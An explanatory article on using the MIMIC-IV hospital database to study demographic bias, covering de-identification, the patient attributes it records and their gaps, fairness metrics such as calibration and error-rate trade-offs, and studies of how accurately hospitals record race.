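# Hospital record data such as MIMIC-IV as a test of demographic bias, and the limits set by which patient attributes are recorded

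## Public hospital databases and how bias is measured with them

Hospital records are one of the main sources of evidence on whether medicine treats some groups of patients worse than others. They hold what doctors measured, ordered and prescribed, what happened to the patient afterwards, and a few patient attributes, such as age, race and insurance. Most hospitals don't share these records. The best-known exception is MIMIC-IV, a public database of emergency and intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its makers removed names, addresses and exact dates. Researchers use it to look for bias in care, in statistical models that predict patient outcomes and, more recently, in language models.

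Public hospital databases are built from electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files hospitals keep on each patient. The US government's primer *Electronic Health Records* lists diagnoses, medications, test results, progress notes, billing data and demographics among an EHR's contents. Many of the problems with bias studies arise because staff fill in these files to treat patients, run the hospital and get paid, rather than to help researchers compare groups such as Black and white patients years later.

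### Why hospitals rarely publish their records

Nearly 96% of US hospitals had a digital record system by 2015, according to *MIMIC-IV*, the database's own documentation (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024). Privacy is the obvious reason for not sharing these records, but cost and academic incentives also discourage it. Merchant's *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard* describes the experience of Tom Pollard, who around 2009 was a PhD student at a large London hospital system that produced plenty of clinical data but had little means of preparing it for research. The data sat in separate systems, and combining it cost money. Academics also advance their careers far more by publishing papers and exclusive analyses than by preparing data for other people. Pollard found an earlier version of MIMIC online, used it for his dissertation, and later moved to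 MIT to help build the next version.

US law lets hospitals share records freely only after de-identification. The federal regulation, the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, gives them two ways to do this. A hospital can have a statistical expert determine and document that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is very small. Or it can delete a fixed list of identifiers, provided it has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The list includes names, phone numbers, photographs, all ages over 89, every part of a date except the year, and every geographic unit smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a zip code where more than 20,000 people share them.

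The HHS Office for Civil Rights acknowledges in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) that both methods lose information and still leave a very small risk of identifying patients. This loss is a problem for research on bias because the details that identify people are often social ones. A street address, for example, would let a researcher look up how poor a patient's neighbourhood is.

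### Building MIMIC-IV and getting access to it

To build MIMIC-IV, a team from MIT and Beth Israel listed every patient who entered the emergency department or an intensive care unit (ICU) between 2008 and 2022, then extracted their records from two systems. The hospital-wide electronic health record supplied laboratory results, orders, prescriptions and billing codes. MetaVision, the bedside system in the ICUs, supplied what staff chart hour by hour, such as infusions, fluid output and heart rate.

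The team then reorganised this material into fewer tables. Johnson and colleagues explain that it was deliberately not cleaned, so that the data would reflect a real hospital. The tables therefore still contain implausible values and, presumably, some wrong entries for patients' race.

The team de-identified the records last. They replaced medical record numbers with random numbers and used software to replace identifying details in the free text with three underscores. They then moved each patient's dates into the years 2100 to 2200, using one random shift per patient. Two blood tests taken from the same patient four hours apart still appear four hours apart, but two patients who both appear to arrive in 2130 may really have come years apart. The database gives the true date only as a three-year window, such as 2014–2016. A researcher can therefore test roughly whether a gap in care narrowed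 over a decade, but not whether it widened in the weeks after a new guideline or on nights when the ICU was full.

MIMIC-IV lists the age of everyone over 89 as 91. The team also removed the Social History section from every discharge summary, judging that it mattered little for medical care and made patients easier to identify. Removing it may well have been right for privacy, but it is the section that would be most useful to someone studying bias.

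MIMIC-IV is hosted on PhysioNet, a repository for medical data that grew out of a collaboration between MIT and Beth Israel and went online in 1999. It is public in the sense that researchers can apply for access. An applicant takes a course on research with human subjects, names an institution, supplies a reference if a student or postdoc, and signs a data use agreement for each dataset. In signing, the applicant promises not to try to identify anyone or share access, to use the data only for scientific research, and to release their code if they openly publish results. The wait is usually one to two weeks, according to MIMIC's access instructions, though in June 2026 PhysioNet warned of significant delays after staffing changes. Since July 2025, PhysioNet has blocked certain datasets for users in China, Russia, Iran and three other countries to comply with a US Justice Department rule.

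In September 2025 PhysioNet reminded users that the agreement forbids sending the data to third parties, including through a company's API, which limits how researchers can test language models on it. PhysioNet strongly recommends running models on the researcher's own machines. It allows a cloud service only if the researcher can verify that the provider doesn't retain the data, train on it or let employees see it. Many commercial services retain data by default, so researchers need to check these conditions before using a commercial model on real MIMIC notes.

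### Who is in the data

The database can be counted by patient, admission or ICU stay, and studies that use different units can get different answers from the same records. A patient is one person, who keeps the same identifier for life. An admission is one hospitalisation. An ICU stay is one unbroken period in intensive care. Changing beds within the ICU does not start a new stay, but going to an ordinary ward and coming back does.

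| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Patients | 364,627 |
| Patients with at least one admission | 223,452 |
| Admissions | 546,028 |
| Patients with at least one ICU stay | 65,366 |
| ICU stays | 94,458 |

Johnson and colleagues give these counts for version 3.0. Version 3.1, which mostly fixed small bugs, came out in October 2024 and was still the version available from PhysioNet (2026) in November 2026.

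Patients with at least one admission average about 2.4 admissions. A study that counts admissions therefore gives extra weight to the chronically ill, and to any demographic group that returns more often than others. The difference between the first two rows matters more. It is the 141,175 patients who came to the emergency department but never became inpatients, either because someone decided not to admit them or because they left. A study of admitted patients starts after that decision, so if doctors admit one group more readily than another at the same level of illness, the inpatients in the two groups are no longer comparable, and researchers cannot detect this from the inpatient tables alone.

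The database excludes anyone who was under 18 at their first visit or on a list of people who needed enhanced protection. Since November 2022 the team has also withheld a test set, initially 15,748 patients, from every public release and kept it for internal use. Despite its size, the database covers only people who came to the emergency department or ICUs of one academic hospital in one city.

### Three questions about bias

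A paper on "bias in MIMIC" may be about any of three things.

Researchers may test whether care is unequal by comparing what staff did for patients from different groups who seemed to need the same thing. For example, they may check whether Black and white patients with the same oxygen reading got the same treatment. It is hard to tell whether the patients' needs were really the same, because the record holds only what staff chose to measure and write down.

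A subgroup audit tests whether a prediction model makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. The researcher runs the model on past patients, checks its predictions against what happened, and compares the errors by group. The audit tests the model rather than the staff's decisions, but those decisions affect the recorded outcomes. For example, a model that predicts who will receive a treatment could be equally accurate for men and women and still have learned that women receive less of it.

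The newest question is whether a language model's answers depend on a patient's identity. In an attribute-swap test, the researcher gives the model the same case twice, changing only the stated race or sex, and checks whether the answer changes. Because the researcher supplies the identity, it doesn't matter whether the hospital recorded it properly. However, the test measures only the model's behaviour on a written case, not how any real patient fared.

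A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a hospital could treat all patients alike and still use a model that works badly for its smallest group.

### Measuring a model's errors

Subgroup audits rely on a few measures, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a model predicts death in hospital and gives every patient a risk of either 50% or 5%. The hospital sets an alarm threshold of 10%, so the model flags the patients at 50% for closer attention. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and more patients die in group A.

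| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 230 | 140 |
| Flagged (predicted risk 50%) | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged patients who died | 200 | 100 |
| Not flagged (predicted risk 5%) | 600 | 800 |
| Unflagged patients who died | 30 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 71% |
| False negative rate | 13% | 29% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 12% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, which is 200 of 230 deaths in group A and 100 of 140 in group B. The false negative rate is the share of those patients whom the model misses. The false positive rate is the share of survivors whom the model flags, which is 200 of 770 in group A and 100 of 860 in group B.

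All three depend on the threshold, which is a medical choice. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. Operating more aggressively on everyone above a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each woman who has cancer. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% defensible. An audit that finds a gap between groups at one threshold may find a different gap at another.

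AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Here the AUROC is 0.80 in both groups, to two decimal places, although the model misses deaths in group B at more than twice the rate in group A. AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, so it does not measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted cancer risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no woman would then qualify for the bigger operation. Similarly, if only group B's risks were divided by ten, the model would flag none of that group's patients, but the group's AUROC would still be 0.80.

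Calibration covers that gap. A model is well calibrated if about half of the patients to whom it gives a 50% risk have the outcome, and likewise for every other risk level. The invented model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, because half of the flagged patients and 5% of the unflagged patients die in each. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a slightly looser definition for comparing groups, requiring only that a given score correspond to the same observed rate in each group. The model meets that definition too.

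### Why the measures conflict

So the model's predictions mean exactly what they should in both groups, and its error rates still differ. This is not a defect that better engineering would remove. Write $p$ for a group's death rate, FNR and FPR for its false negative and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged patients who die. Of all patients in the group, the flagged who die make up $p(1-\text{FNR})$ and the flagged who survive make up $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$. The ratio of survivors to deaths among the flagged is also, by definition, $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the equation in Chouldechova's paper:

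$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV but different death rates, their FPRs and FNRs cannot both match unless the model raises no false alarms or flags none of the patients who die. In the example, matching group B's error rates to group A's would mean flagging about 122 of the group B patients who died and 223 of those who survived. An alarm would then mean a 35% chance of death in group B and a 50% chance in group A, so a nurse would need to know the patient's group to judge the risk.

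Chouldechova showed how two tests of fairness can conflict in criminal courts. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS, a score for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind it replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label indicated the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with rates that far apart, any score that passed the company's test would fail the journalists' test. Chouldechova also describes a related proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that calibration conflicts with giving both groups the same average score among people who reoffend and the same average score among people who do not.

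Which measure should be equal across groups depends on what an alarm does to the person flagged, not on the arithmetic alone. In a courtroom, a high score can mean a longer sentence, so the harm comes from false positives. In a hospital, an alarm usually brings more attention, so group B, with 29% of its deaths unflagged, has the stronger complaint, although group A gets more of the needless tests.

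The outcome rates may also be unreliable, because they come from the same records. MIMIC-IV takes deaths after discharge from Massachusetts state records, and only for one year. A patient who went home to another state and died there may count as a survivor, and a correct prediction of that death would then count as a false alarm.

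## The patient attributes MIMIC-IV records

MIMIC-IV records six attributes that researchers can use to compare groups of patients: race, gender, age, insurance, language and marital status. Gender and age are in the patients table, which has one row per person. The other four are in the admissions table, which has one row per hospital stay. According to MIMIC's documentation, the admissions data come from the hospital's admission, discharge and transfer system, the administrative software that registers patients and tracks where they go.

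The patient counts below come from Brown University's *Dataset Demographics*, a breakdown of MIMIC-IV version 3.1, and cover the 223,452 patients with at least one admission. *Dataset Demographics* does not count patients by marital status, so the marital categories come from *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), a study of the same hospital's emergency department.

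| Attribute | Source table | Possible values | Inpatients | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | Admissions | 33 codes | 148,345 white; 28,863 Black; 12,018 Hispanic or Latino; 9,752 Asian | 22,409 unknown, other, unable to obtain or declined |
| Gender | Patients | F or M | 117,736 female; 105,716 male | No third value |
| Age | Patients | Whole years, with 91 for everyone over 89 | Median 61 at admission | No exact age over 89 |
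| Insurance | Admissions | Medicare, Medicaid, private, self-pay, no charge, other | 88,674 Medicare; 83,068 private; 38,257 Medicaid; 7,003 other; 147 no charge | 6,303 under none of the types counted |
| Language | Admissions | 24 named languages, or other | 202,713 English; 20,105 another language | 634 under none of the languages counted |
| Marital status | Admissions | Single, married, widowed, divorced | No count | Some blank entries |

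A patient with five admissions has five entries for race, insurance, language and marital status. These entries can differ, sometimes correctly, as when a patient turns 65 and moves to Medicare or loses a spouse. Brown University gives each patient a single value without explaining how it chose. The choice slightly changes the totals for race. The detailed white codes add up to 148,345 patients, but Brown's condensed list has 147,029 white patients, presumably because patients with conflicting entries were handled differently. Anyone who audits a model on MIMIC-IV also has to choose which value to use for each patient, so two teams can get different groups from identical files.

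### Race and ethnicity

Race and ethnicity share one field. A Black patient from a Dominican family therefore has to go under a Black code, under "Hispanic/Latino - Dominican", or under "Multiple race/ethnicity", which only 220 patients have. These are all 33 codes, grouped by the first word of the code where there is one to group by:

| Group | Patients | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| White | 148,345 | White 137,946; Other European 6,548; Russian 2,299; Eastern European 813; Brazilian 739 |
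| Black | 28,863 | African American 23,404; Cape Verdean 2,357; Caribbean Island 1,580; African 1,522 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 12,018 | Puerto Rican 3,863; no further detail 2,618; Dominican 2,520; Guatemalan 780; Salvadoran 579; Mexican 470; Colombian 433; Honduran 288; Cuban 240; Central American 227 |
| Asian | 9,752 | No further detail 4,182; Chinese 3,526; South East Asian 869; Asian Indian 826; Korean 349 |
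| Codes outside these groups | 2,065 | Portuguese 738; American Indian or Alaska Native 481; South American 369; Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander 257; multiple race/ethnicity 220 |
| No informative code | 22,409 | Unknown 9,552; other 9,391; unable to obtain 2,468; declined to answer 998 |

A tenth of inpatients have no informative race code. Even if "other" counts as an answer, 13,018 patients have no recorded race, more than the number with a Hispanic or Latino code. Dropping these patients and treating the rest as typical would be risky. Staff are presumably less able to get an answer from patients who arrive unconscious, who are also more likely to die. Patients who decline to answer may also differ from others, for example in how much they trust the hospital.

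Small groups are a separate problem. MIMIC-IV includes 481 American Indian or Alaska Native inpatients, about one in 460. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) report in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that 2.1% of admissions in version 2.2 ended in death in hospital. If these 481 patients had the average number of admissions and died at that rate, the database would include about 25 of their deaths. Each death that a model failed to predict would then lower its sensitivity for the group by four percentage points. Researchers usually keep only part of the data for testing, which leaves even fewer deaths.

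The detailed codes also miss many distinctions. About 43% of Asian patients have only the code "Asian". There is no code for Middle Eastern or North African patients, although 303 inpatients have Arabic as their primary language and 166 have Persian. There is a code for "White - Brazilian" but none for Black Brazilian patients. It's hard to know how much of this reflects the hospital's own list, because MIMIC's makers merged some codes to protect privacy. MIMIC's *The edstays table*, which documents the emergency department data, mentions that they merged very small groups into broader ones, but not which groups. Researchers then merge the codes further, in ways that vary between studies.

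Staff record race again at each admission, so a patient's recorded race can change even if the patient's own answer would not. This also happens in Michigan, where 1.7% of adults with repeat emergency visits had a different race or ethnicity on file at different visits, according to the University of Michigan's *Same ER. Same patient. Different visit. Different race and ethnicity?* Researchers who use each patient's first entry will therefore classify some people differently from those who use the last or the most common entry.

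### Who records race, and how

Self-report is the standard for checking recorded race, so it matters whether staff asked the patient or guessed. Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, examined MIMIC-IV's documentation, its descriptive article, its PhysioNet page and its laboratory's website, partly to find what they leave out. The only explanation Barlas found for the race, insurance, language and marital status fields was a note that the values may change from stay to stay. The documentation also calls the race field "race" in the list of columns and "ethnicity" in the description underneath.

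Gender is the only attribute for which Barlas explicitly asks how staff determined the value. But the question applies equally to race, and those four sources don't answer it. Barlas recommends that when demographic data come from another department of an institution, a dataset's creators ask that department how it collected them. For MIMIC-IV, that would mean asking the people who run patient registration at Beth Israel what question they put to patients and what they enter when a patient can't reply.

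Some papers nevertheless treat the attributes as self-reported. Coggan and colleagues, for example, describe gender and race in their emergency department data this way. MIMIC's documentation of that data gives some support for this on race, which it describes as the patient's "self-reported race". But it describes gender as "administrative gender as documented in the hospital system", which is different from self-report. Barlas's paper did not cover the emergency department data.

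So it is reasonable to call race in the emergency department data "self-reported", if one trusts a single phrase that gives no details. For the admissions table, which most studies of inpatients use, that description is an assumption. The codes include "declined to answer" and "unable to obtain", which staff would have little use for if they never asked, so they probably asked at least some patients. How often they guessed instead is unknown. Studies at other hospitals have compared such entries with what patients say, but no one can repeat that check with MIMIC-IV's public files because they contain no independent answer from the patient.

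### Gender and age

MIMIC-IV records every patient's gender as either F or M. Of its 364,627 patients, including those the hospital never admitted, 191,984 are female and 172,643 are male. Women make up 53% of inpatients but 44% of ICU patients, so the majority sex depends on whether a study uses all inpatients or just those in the ICU.

The meaning of the letter is much less clear. MIMIC's documentation of the patients table defines gender as "the genotypical sex of the patient", which would mean sex as determined by genes. The descriptive article by Johnson and colleagues calls it "administrative gender". As Barlas points out, it is implausible that the hospital ran a genetic test on everyone. The value could have come from an identity document, a form the patient filled in, or a staff member's impression of the patient's appearance.

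For most patients these would give the same letter. For transgender and intersex patients they may not, and nothing in the field identifies those patients. *Sex Trouble* (2022), a paper on sex and gender in medical machine learning, uses the term *sex confusion* for not knowing what a dataset's sex field means. This confusion can affect medical results as well as social ones. For example, some laboratory tests have different normal ranges for men and women, and a researcher can't tell whether the recorded letter or the patient's hormones should decide which range applies.

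The patients table also records gender as constant, with one value per person, whereas the emergency department data hold one value per visit. Coggan and colleagues kept patients whose recorded gender or race varied between visits. Such a change might be a correction, a typing error or a transition, and the database doesn't show which.

The patients table gives each person's age in one reference year, and researchers add or subtract years to get the person's age at admissions in other years. MIMIC-IV doesn't include birthdays, so the result can be off by a year. Half of the ages at admission fall between 45 and 74.

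MIMIC-IV merges all patients over 89 into one age group. In Coggan and colleagues' data, patients aged 90 or older account for 3% of emergency visits and 6% of visits that led to admission. A model could work well at 90 and badly at 98, and an audit of MIMIC-IV could not detect the difference. Barlas criticises the makers for not explaining why they merged these ages. The documentation could be clearer, but the federal list of identifiers explains the merging.

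### Insurance before and after version 3.0

Insurance type is the closest indicator in MIMIC-IV of whether a patient is poor. Medicaid is the US public programme for people with very low incomes, while Medicare covers people over 65 and those with certain disabilities. *Peeking into a black box, the fairness and generalizability*, an audit of a model built on the earlier MIMIC-III database, used insurance type as a proxy for socioeconomic status, as do many other studies.

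Until July 2024, this proxy was very crude because MIMIC-IV recorded insurance only as Medicare, Medicaid or "Other". More than half of admissions were "Other", which combined privately insured patients with uninsured ones. Version 3.0 added categories for private insurance, self-pay and no charge. Johnson and colleagues say they did this to match other databases, such as the National Inpatient Sample, a large US collection of hospital stays.

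| Insurance | Version 2.2, share of admissions | Version 3.1, share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 37.2% | 39.7% |
| Medicaid | 9.6% | 17.1% |
| Private | Not a category | 37.2% |
| No charge | Not a category | 0.1% |
| Other | 53.2% | 3.1% |
| Not under any type counted | None | 2.8% |

Researchers using version 2.2 could not determine whether privately insured patients got more tests than uninsured ones, or whether a model missed more deaths among patients who paid for their own care. They could compare Medicaid patients with those listed under "Other", but finding no difference would have been hard to interpret because "Other" included both the best-insured patients and some of the worst-insured.

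The old "Other" category probably also included many people whom the team now counts under Medicaid. Medicaid's share rose from 9.6% to 17.1%. Some change is unsurprising, because the two columns use different units and version 3.0 added patients from 2020 to 2022. But those three years contributed only about a fifth of all admissions, which seems too few to produce a rise this large. If the old "Other" did include Medicaid patients, older studies that compared Medicaid patients with everyone else had some of them in the wrong group.

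Uninsured patients are still hard to identify under the new categories. The release notes list "Self-pay" as a value, but Brown University's breakdown has no self-pay row and shows 6,303 patients with no insurance type. Some of these patients may be self-paying, or their entries may just be blank. A researcher with access should count the raw values before planning a study of uninsured patients. The no-charge group has only 147 people, too few to use as a substitute.

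Medicare is also a weak indicator of income. Rich and poor 80-year-olds will often both be listed under it, and some older people also have Medicaid, but the field records only one type of insurance. Insurance type therefore indicates income better for younger adults than for older ones, who make up a large share of ICU patients. A study that compares Medicare patients with privately insured patients without adjusting for age will mostly be comparing older people with younger ones.

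### Language and marital status

Version 3.0 also changed the language field. Before then it identified English speakers and gave "?" for the others. It now gives each patient's primary language, and 20,105 inpatients, or 9%, have one other than English:

| Patients | Primary language |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | Spanish 6,783; Chinese 3,369; Russian 2,415; Kabuverdianu (Cape Verdean Creole) 1,750; Portuguese 1,452; Haitian 1,003 |
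| 200 to 1,000 | Other 608; Vietnamese 494; Arabic 303; Italian 302; Greek 277 |
| 150 to 199 | Persian 166; Korean 160; American Sign Language 152 |
| 100 to 149 | Thai 124; Polish 123; Amharic 104; Khmer 103 |
| Under 100 | Hindi 95; Japanese 92; French 82; Bengali 67; Armenian 45; Somali 36 |

Studies on older versions could test whether patients with "?" fared worse than English speakers, but not whether the problem was specific to some languages. This matters because a hospital can probably find a Spanish interpreter at night more easily than an Amharic one. If Spanish speakers did as well as English speakers while speakers of rarer languages did much worse, the old data would have shown only a modest average gap.

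The language field also adds detail that the race codes lack. For example, a patient whose recorded race is "Asian" may have Khmer or Hindi as a primary language. But the field doesn't record how well the patient speaks English or whether an interpreter was present, and "Chinese" covers both Mandarin and Cantonese speakers, who may need different interpreters. Language can't replace a detailed race code, because most people who speak English well will appear as English speakers whatever their background.

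A researcher who relies on MIMIC's documentation website could easily miss these changes. The list of changes there still gives version 2.2 as the latest, and the page on the admissions table limits the language field to ten characters, which is too short for "Kabuverdianu". The release notes on PhysioNet have the current description. It is worth checking which version each paper used before comparing their insurance or language results.

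Marital status has changed less but is less informative. The four categories in Coggan and colleagues' study don't include unmarried couples who live together. Researchers might want the field because a spouse can bring a patient to hospital earlier, argue with staff, or provide care at home, but a patient listed as single may have a partner who does all of this. Widowed patients are mostly old, so comparisons by marital status also need to adjust for age.

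### Patients seen only in the emergency department

MIMIC-IV records insurance, language and marital status by admission, so it has none of them for the 141,175 patients who never became inpatients. Their age and gender are in the patients table. Their race may be in MIMIC-IV-ED, a companion dataset that researchers can link to the main one. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) report in *MIMIC-IV-ED* that the dataset covers about 425,000 emergency visits between 2011 and 2019 and has included race and gender for each visit since an update in May 2022. For one of these patients whose only visit was in 2009 or 2021, the records therefore include age and gender but not race.

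| Attribute | Patients with an admission | Emergency department only, 2011–2019 | Emergency department only, other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Race | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insurance, language, marital status | Yes | No | No |

Some patients who went home from the emergency department were admitted to hospital at another time. A researcher could fill in their language from the record of that admission fairly safely. Filling in their insurance this way is riskier, because people gain and lose coverage, sometimes as a result of the illness that later put them in hospital.

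The database is most likely to lack insurance and language for young, Black and Hispanic patients, who are often the people a study of bias is about, because they account for a larger share of emergency visits that end without admission than of those that end with one. In Coggan and colleagues' data, which cover 389,835 emergency visits, Black patients made 25% of the visits without admission but only 17% of those with one. For Hispanic patients the figures were 10% and 6%, and for white patients 53% and 68%. Adults under 30 made a quarter of the visits without admission and under 7% of the others.

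This limits what researchers can learn about the decision to admit. Coggan and colleagues found that Black patients had lower odds of admission than white patients even after matching on triage score, vital signs and other measures of illness. They could not adjust for insurance or language, which might explain part of that gap, because both are recorded only for admitted patients. They could adjust for both when they studied how long patients waited for admission, because that analysis included only patients who were admitted.

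Which patients count as admitted depends on the definition. Brown University counts 203,016 emergency visits that led to a hospital admission, but only 158,010 with "admitted" recorded as the outcome. Observation stays, in which staff keep a patient for monitoring, may explain part of the difference, since the admissions table includes several types of them. Researchers who define admission by the outcome field will therefore find insurance entries for many "non-admitted" patients, and should not treat those patients as typical of people who went straight home.

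### What MIMIC-IV does not record

Many attributes that matter to research on bias are missing entirely from MIMIC-IV. De-identification explains why some are missing, but for most there is no evidence that the MIMIC-IV team ever extracted them from the hospital's systems.

| Missing attribute | Reason | Nearest substitute in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Address or zip code | De-identification excludes it | None |
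| Social History section of notes | De-identification removed it | Other sections of the notes |
| Religion | In MIMIC-III; dropped from MIMIC-IV | None |
| Income | No sign of extraction | Insurance |
| Education | No sign of extraction | None |
| Gender identity | No sign of extraction | F or M |
| Sexual orientation | No sign of extraction | None |
| Disability | No sign of extraction as an attribute | Diagnosis codes; Medicare before 65 |
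| Skin tone | No sign of extraction | Recorded race |

Whether a missing attribute can be added depends on why it is missing. The hospital certainly had patients' addresses, so its staff could use them to look up each patient's neighbourhood and release only a broad measure of poverty. US privacy rules would also have allowed the release of the first three digits of most zip codes, but neither the patients table nor the admissions table has a column for them. If the hospital never asked about sexual orientation, however, relaxing the privacy rules would not recover it, and researchers would need to get it from another source.

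MIMIC-IV omits religion, although the older MIMIC-III includes it. MIMIC-III's documentation shows that religion came from the same registration data as race and insurance, so the hospital did record it, at least in those years. MIMIC's guide to the differences between the two databases lists religion as a column the team removed, but gives no reason. Privacy is a plausible one, but US de-identification rules do not list religion as an identifier. A researcher studying religion and end-of-life care, for example, has to use MIMIC-III, which covers patients from 2012 or earlier.

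The substitutes for disability are particularly rough. Medicare coverage before 65 usually means that a patient has a qualifying disability, but it doesn't show which one, and it misses disabled people with other insurance. Most of the 152 users of American Sign Language are presumably deaf, but many deaf people don't sign. Diagnosis codes can identify conditions such as paralysis or blindness, but coders assign these codes for billing, so the codes are likely to miss disabilities that didn't affect the stay.

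Clinical notes may supply some of the missing attributes. Their Social History sections, which usually cover work, housing, family, smoking and alcohol, have been removed, and Barlas argues that this makes it more important for researchers to use what remains. Other sections can still mention that a patient was homeless or used a wheelchair. But the notes don't cover every patient. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV-Note*, count 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, while the current database has 223,452 inpatients. Doctors also mention such facts inconsistently, so a note that doesn't mention homelessness is weak evidence that the patient had a home. If doctors write about housing more often for some racial groups than for others, the notes will add another bias.

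The database also doesn't record the race, gender or age of staff, who appear only as random codes. Coggan and colleagues cite research in which physicians communicated less well with patients of a different race. A researcher using MIMIC-IV can check whether the same doctor admitted many patients, but not whether the doctor and those patients were of the same race.

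## How accurately hospitals record race, ethnicity and gender

No published study appears to have compared Beth Israel's entries for race, ethnicity or gender with its patients' own answers. Researchers have checked such entries at other hospitals and clinics by surveying patients, comparing entries from different visits, or linking medical records to the US Census. They report error rates from under 2% to 66%. Much of that range comes from differences in what each study counted as an error, especially whether it counted blank entries.

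### Asking patients and parents

Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, surveyed 4,333 parents at Michigan's three largest paediatric health systems. Parents gave their child's race and ethnicity on a form with the same options as their health system's records. When the researchers required every designation to agree, the parent's answer on race matched the record for between 41% and 78% of children, depending on the system. They then merged the detailed categories into five or six broad groups and put each child with several races into a single minority group, with Black taking priority. The match rates rose to 88%, 79% and 82% in the three systems. Most studies of bias use broad groups like these, so the higher figures are more relevant.

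The averages hide large differences between groups. This table gives the share of children in each group, according to their parents, whom the record put in the same group:

| Parent's answer | System A (17 race options) | System B (6 options) | System C (49 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96% | 87% | 77% |
| Black | 90% | 71% | 91% |
| Asian | 79% | 52% | 44% |
| Middle Eastern | 16% | Not an option | 56% |
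| American Indian or Pacific Islander | 32% | 24% | 0% |
| Hispanic (separate question) | 81% | 79% | 33% |

The zero for system C is based on seven children. The scoring rule also explains some of the low figures for American Indian children. A child whose parent ticked both "White" and "American Indian" counted as American Indian, so a record with only "White" counted as wrong.

The counts that Freed and colleagues publish add up to about 730 mismatches after merging, and in 500 of them the record was blank or had "other". Only about 5% of all the children had a specific race on file that their parent had not given. Researchers usually drop blank entries, which makes a group smaller, but keep wrong ones, which mixes groups together. Hospitals also differ in which mistake is more common. Of the 33 Black children whom system A's records missed, 21 had "White" on file. Of the 77 whom system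 B's records missed, 60 had "other" or nothing.

Records are least accurate for patients with more than one racial or ethnic identity. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, interviewed the caregivers of 561 patients at a children's health system in Kansas City. About three-quarters of the records matched the caregivers' descriptions. Records were correct for 98% of children described only as Black, 96% of those described only as white and 94% of those described only as Hispanic. They were correct for just 55% of children described as Black and another identity, and 33% of those described as white or Hispanic and another identity. Caregivers described 42 children as American Indian or Alaska Native, always together with another identity, but the records listed only six.

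Some of this gap arises because interviewers, unlike registration staff, invited caregivers after each question to add any other words they used for the child's heritage, background or ancestry. It is also unclear whether the caregiver's or the teenager's answer should count. Of the 96 teenagers who named an identity, 18 had a caregiver who reported something different, often just a more general or more precise term.

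Gutman, Lion and colleagues (2023), in *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity*, surveyed 206 parents in a Florida children's emergency department and found wrong or missing entries in the hospital records of 27% of the children, including all 17 multiracial ones. The records had errors for 27 of the 31 Hispanic children, but correctly listed 25 of the 31 as Hispanic. Most of these errors were in the separate race field, which the hospital required even though half of these children's parents chose "Hispanic" and no race. Staff had usually entered "other race". A researcher who put all Hispanic patients in one group, whatever their race, would have classified those 25 children correctly.

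*Challenges with quality of race and ethnicity data in observational databases* (Polubriaginof, Ryan and colleagues, 2019) found that a New York healthcare system had no known race or ethnicity for 57% of its 2.4 million patients. When patients filled in their own details on paper, 86% gave usable answers, and 66% gave answers that differed from the record. That 66% presumably includes many patients whose record had no known race or ethnicity, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the recorded races were false. *Discrepancies in Race and Ethnicity in the Electronic Health Record* (2023) found that recorded race differed from self-report for 10% of 476 mostly young patients.

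The survey closest to Boston, *Accuracy of race, ethnicity, and language preference in an electronic health record* (2015), covers 569 adult smokers in Massachusetts, mostly from minority or low-income groups, at 13 primary care clinics. Of these patients, 27% described themselves as African American, but only 20% were recorded that way. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (Hudson, van Staden and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same study that the records identified 71% of Black patients and 84% of Hispanic patients, and wrongly gave either label to almost nobody. The Michigan records had the same one-sided error, and parents confirmed at least 97% of the "Black" entries in all three systems. So a "Black" entry is usually right, but the records may miss some Black patients.

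### Comparing one visit with the next

When a hospital registers the same patient more than once, researchers can compare the entries without conducting a survey. Salhi, Macy and colleagues (2024) did this in *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity*, using records from 42 Michigan hospitals for patients who came at least twice to the same hospital or health system's emergency departments. The recorded race or ethnicity changed between visits for 6,913 of 403,587 adults (1.7%) and 8,523 of 121,839 children (7.0%).

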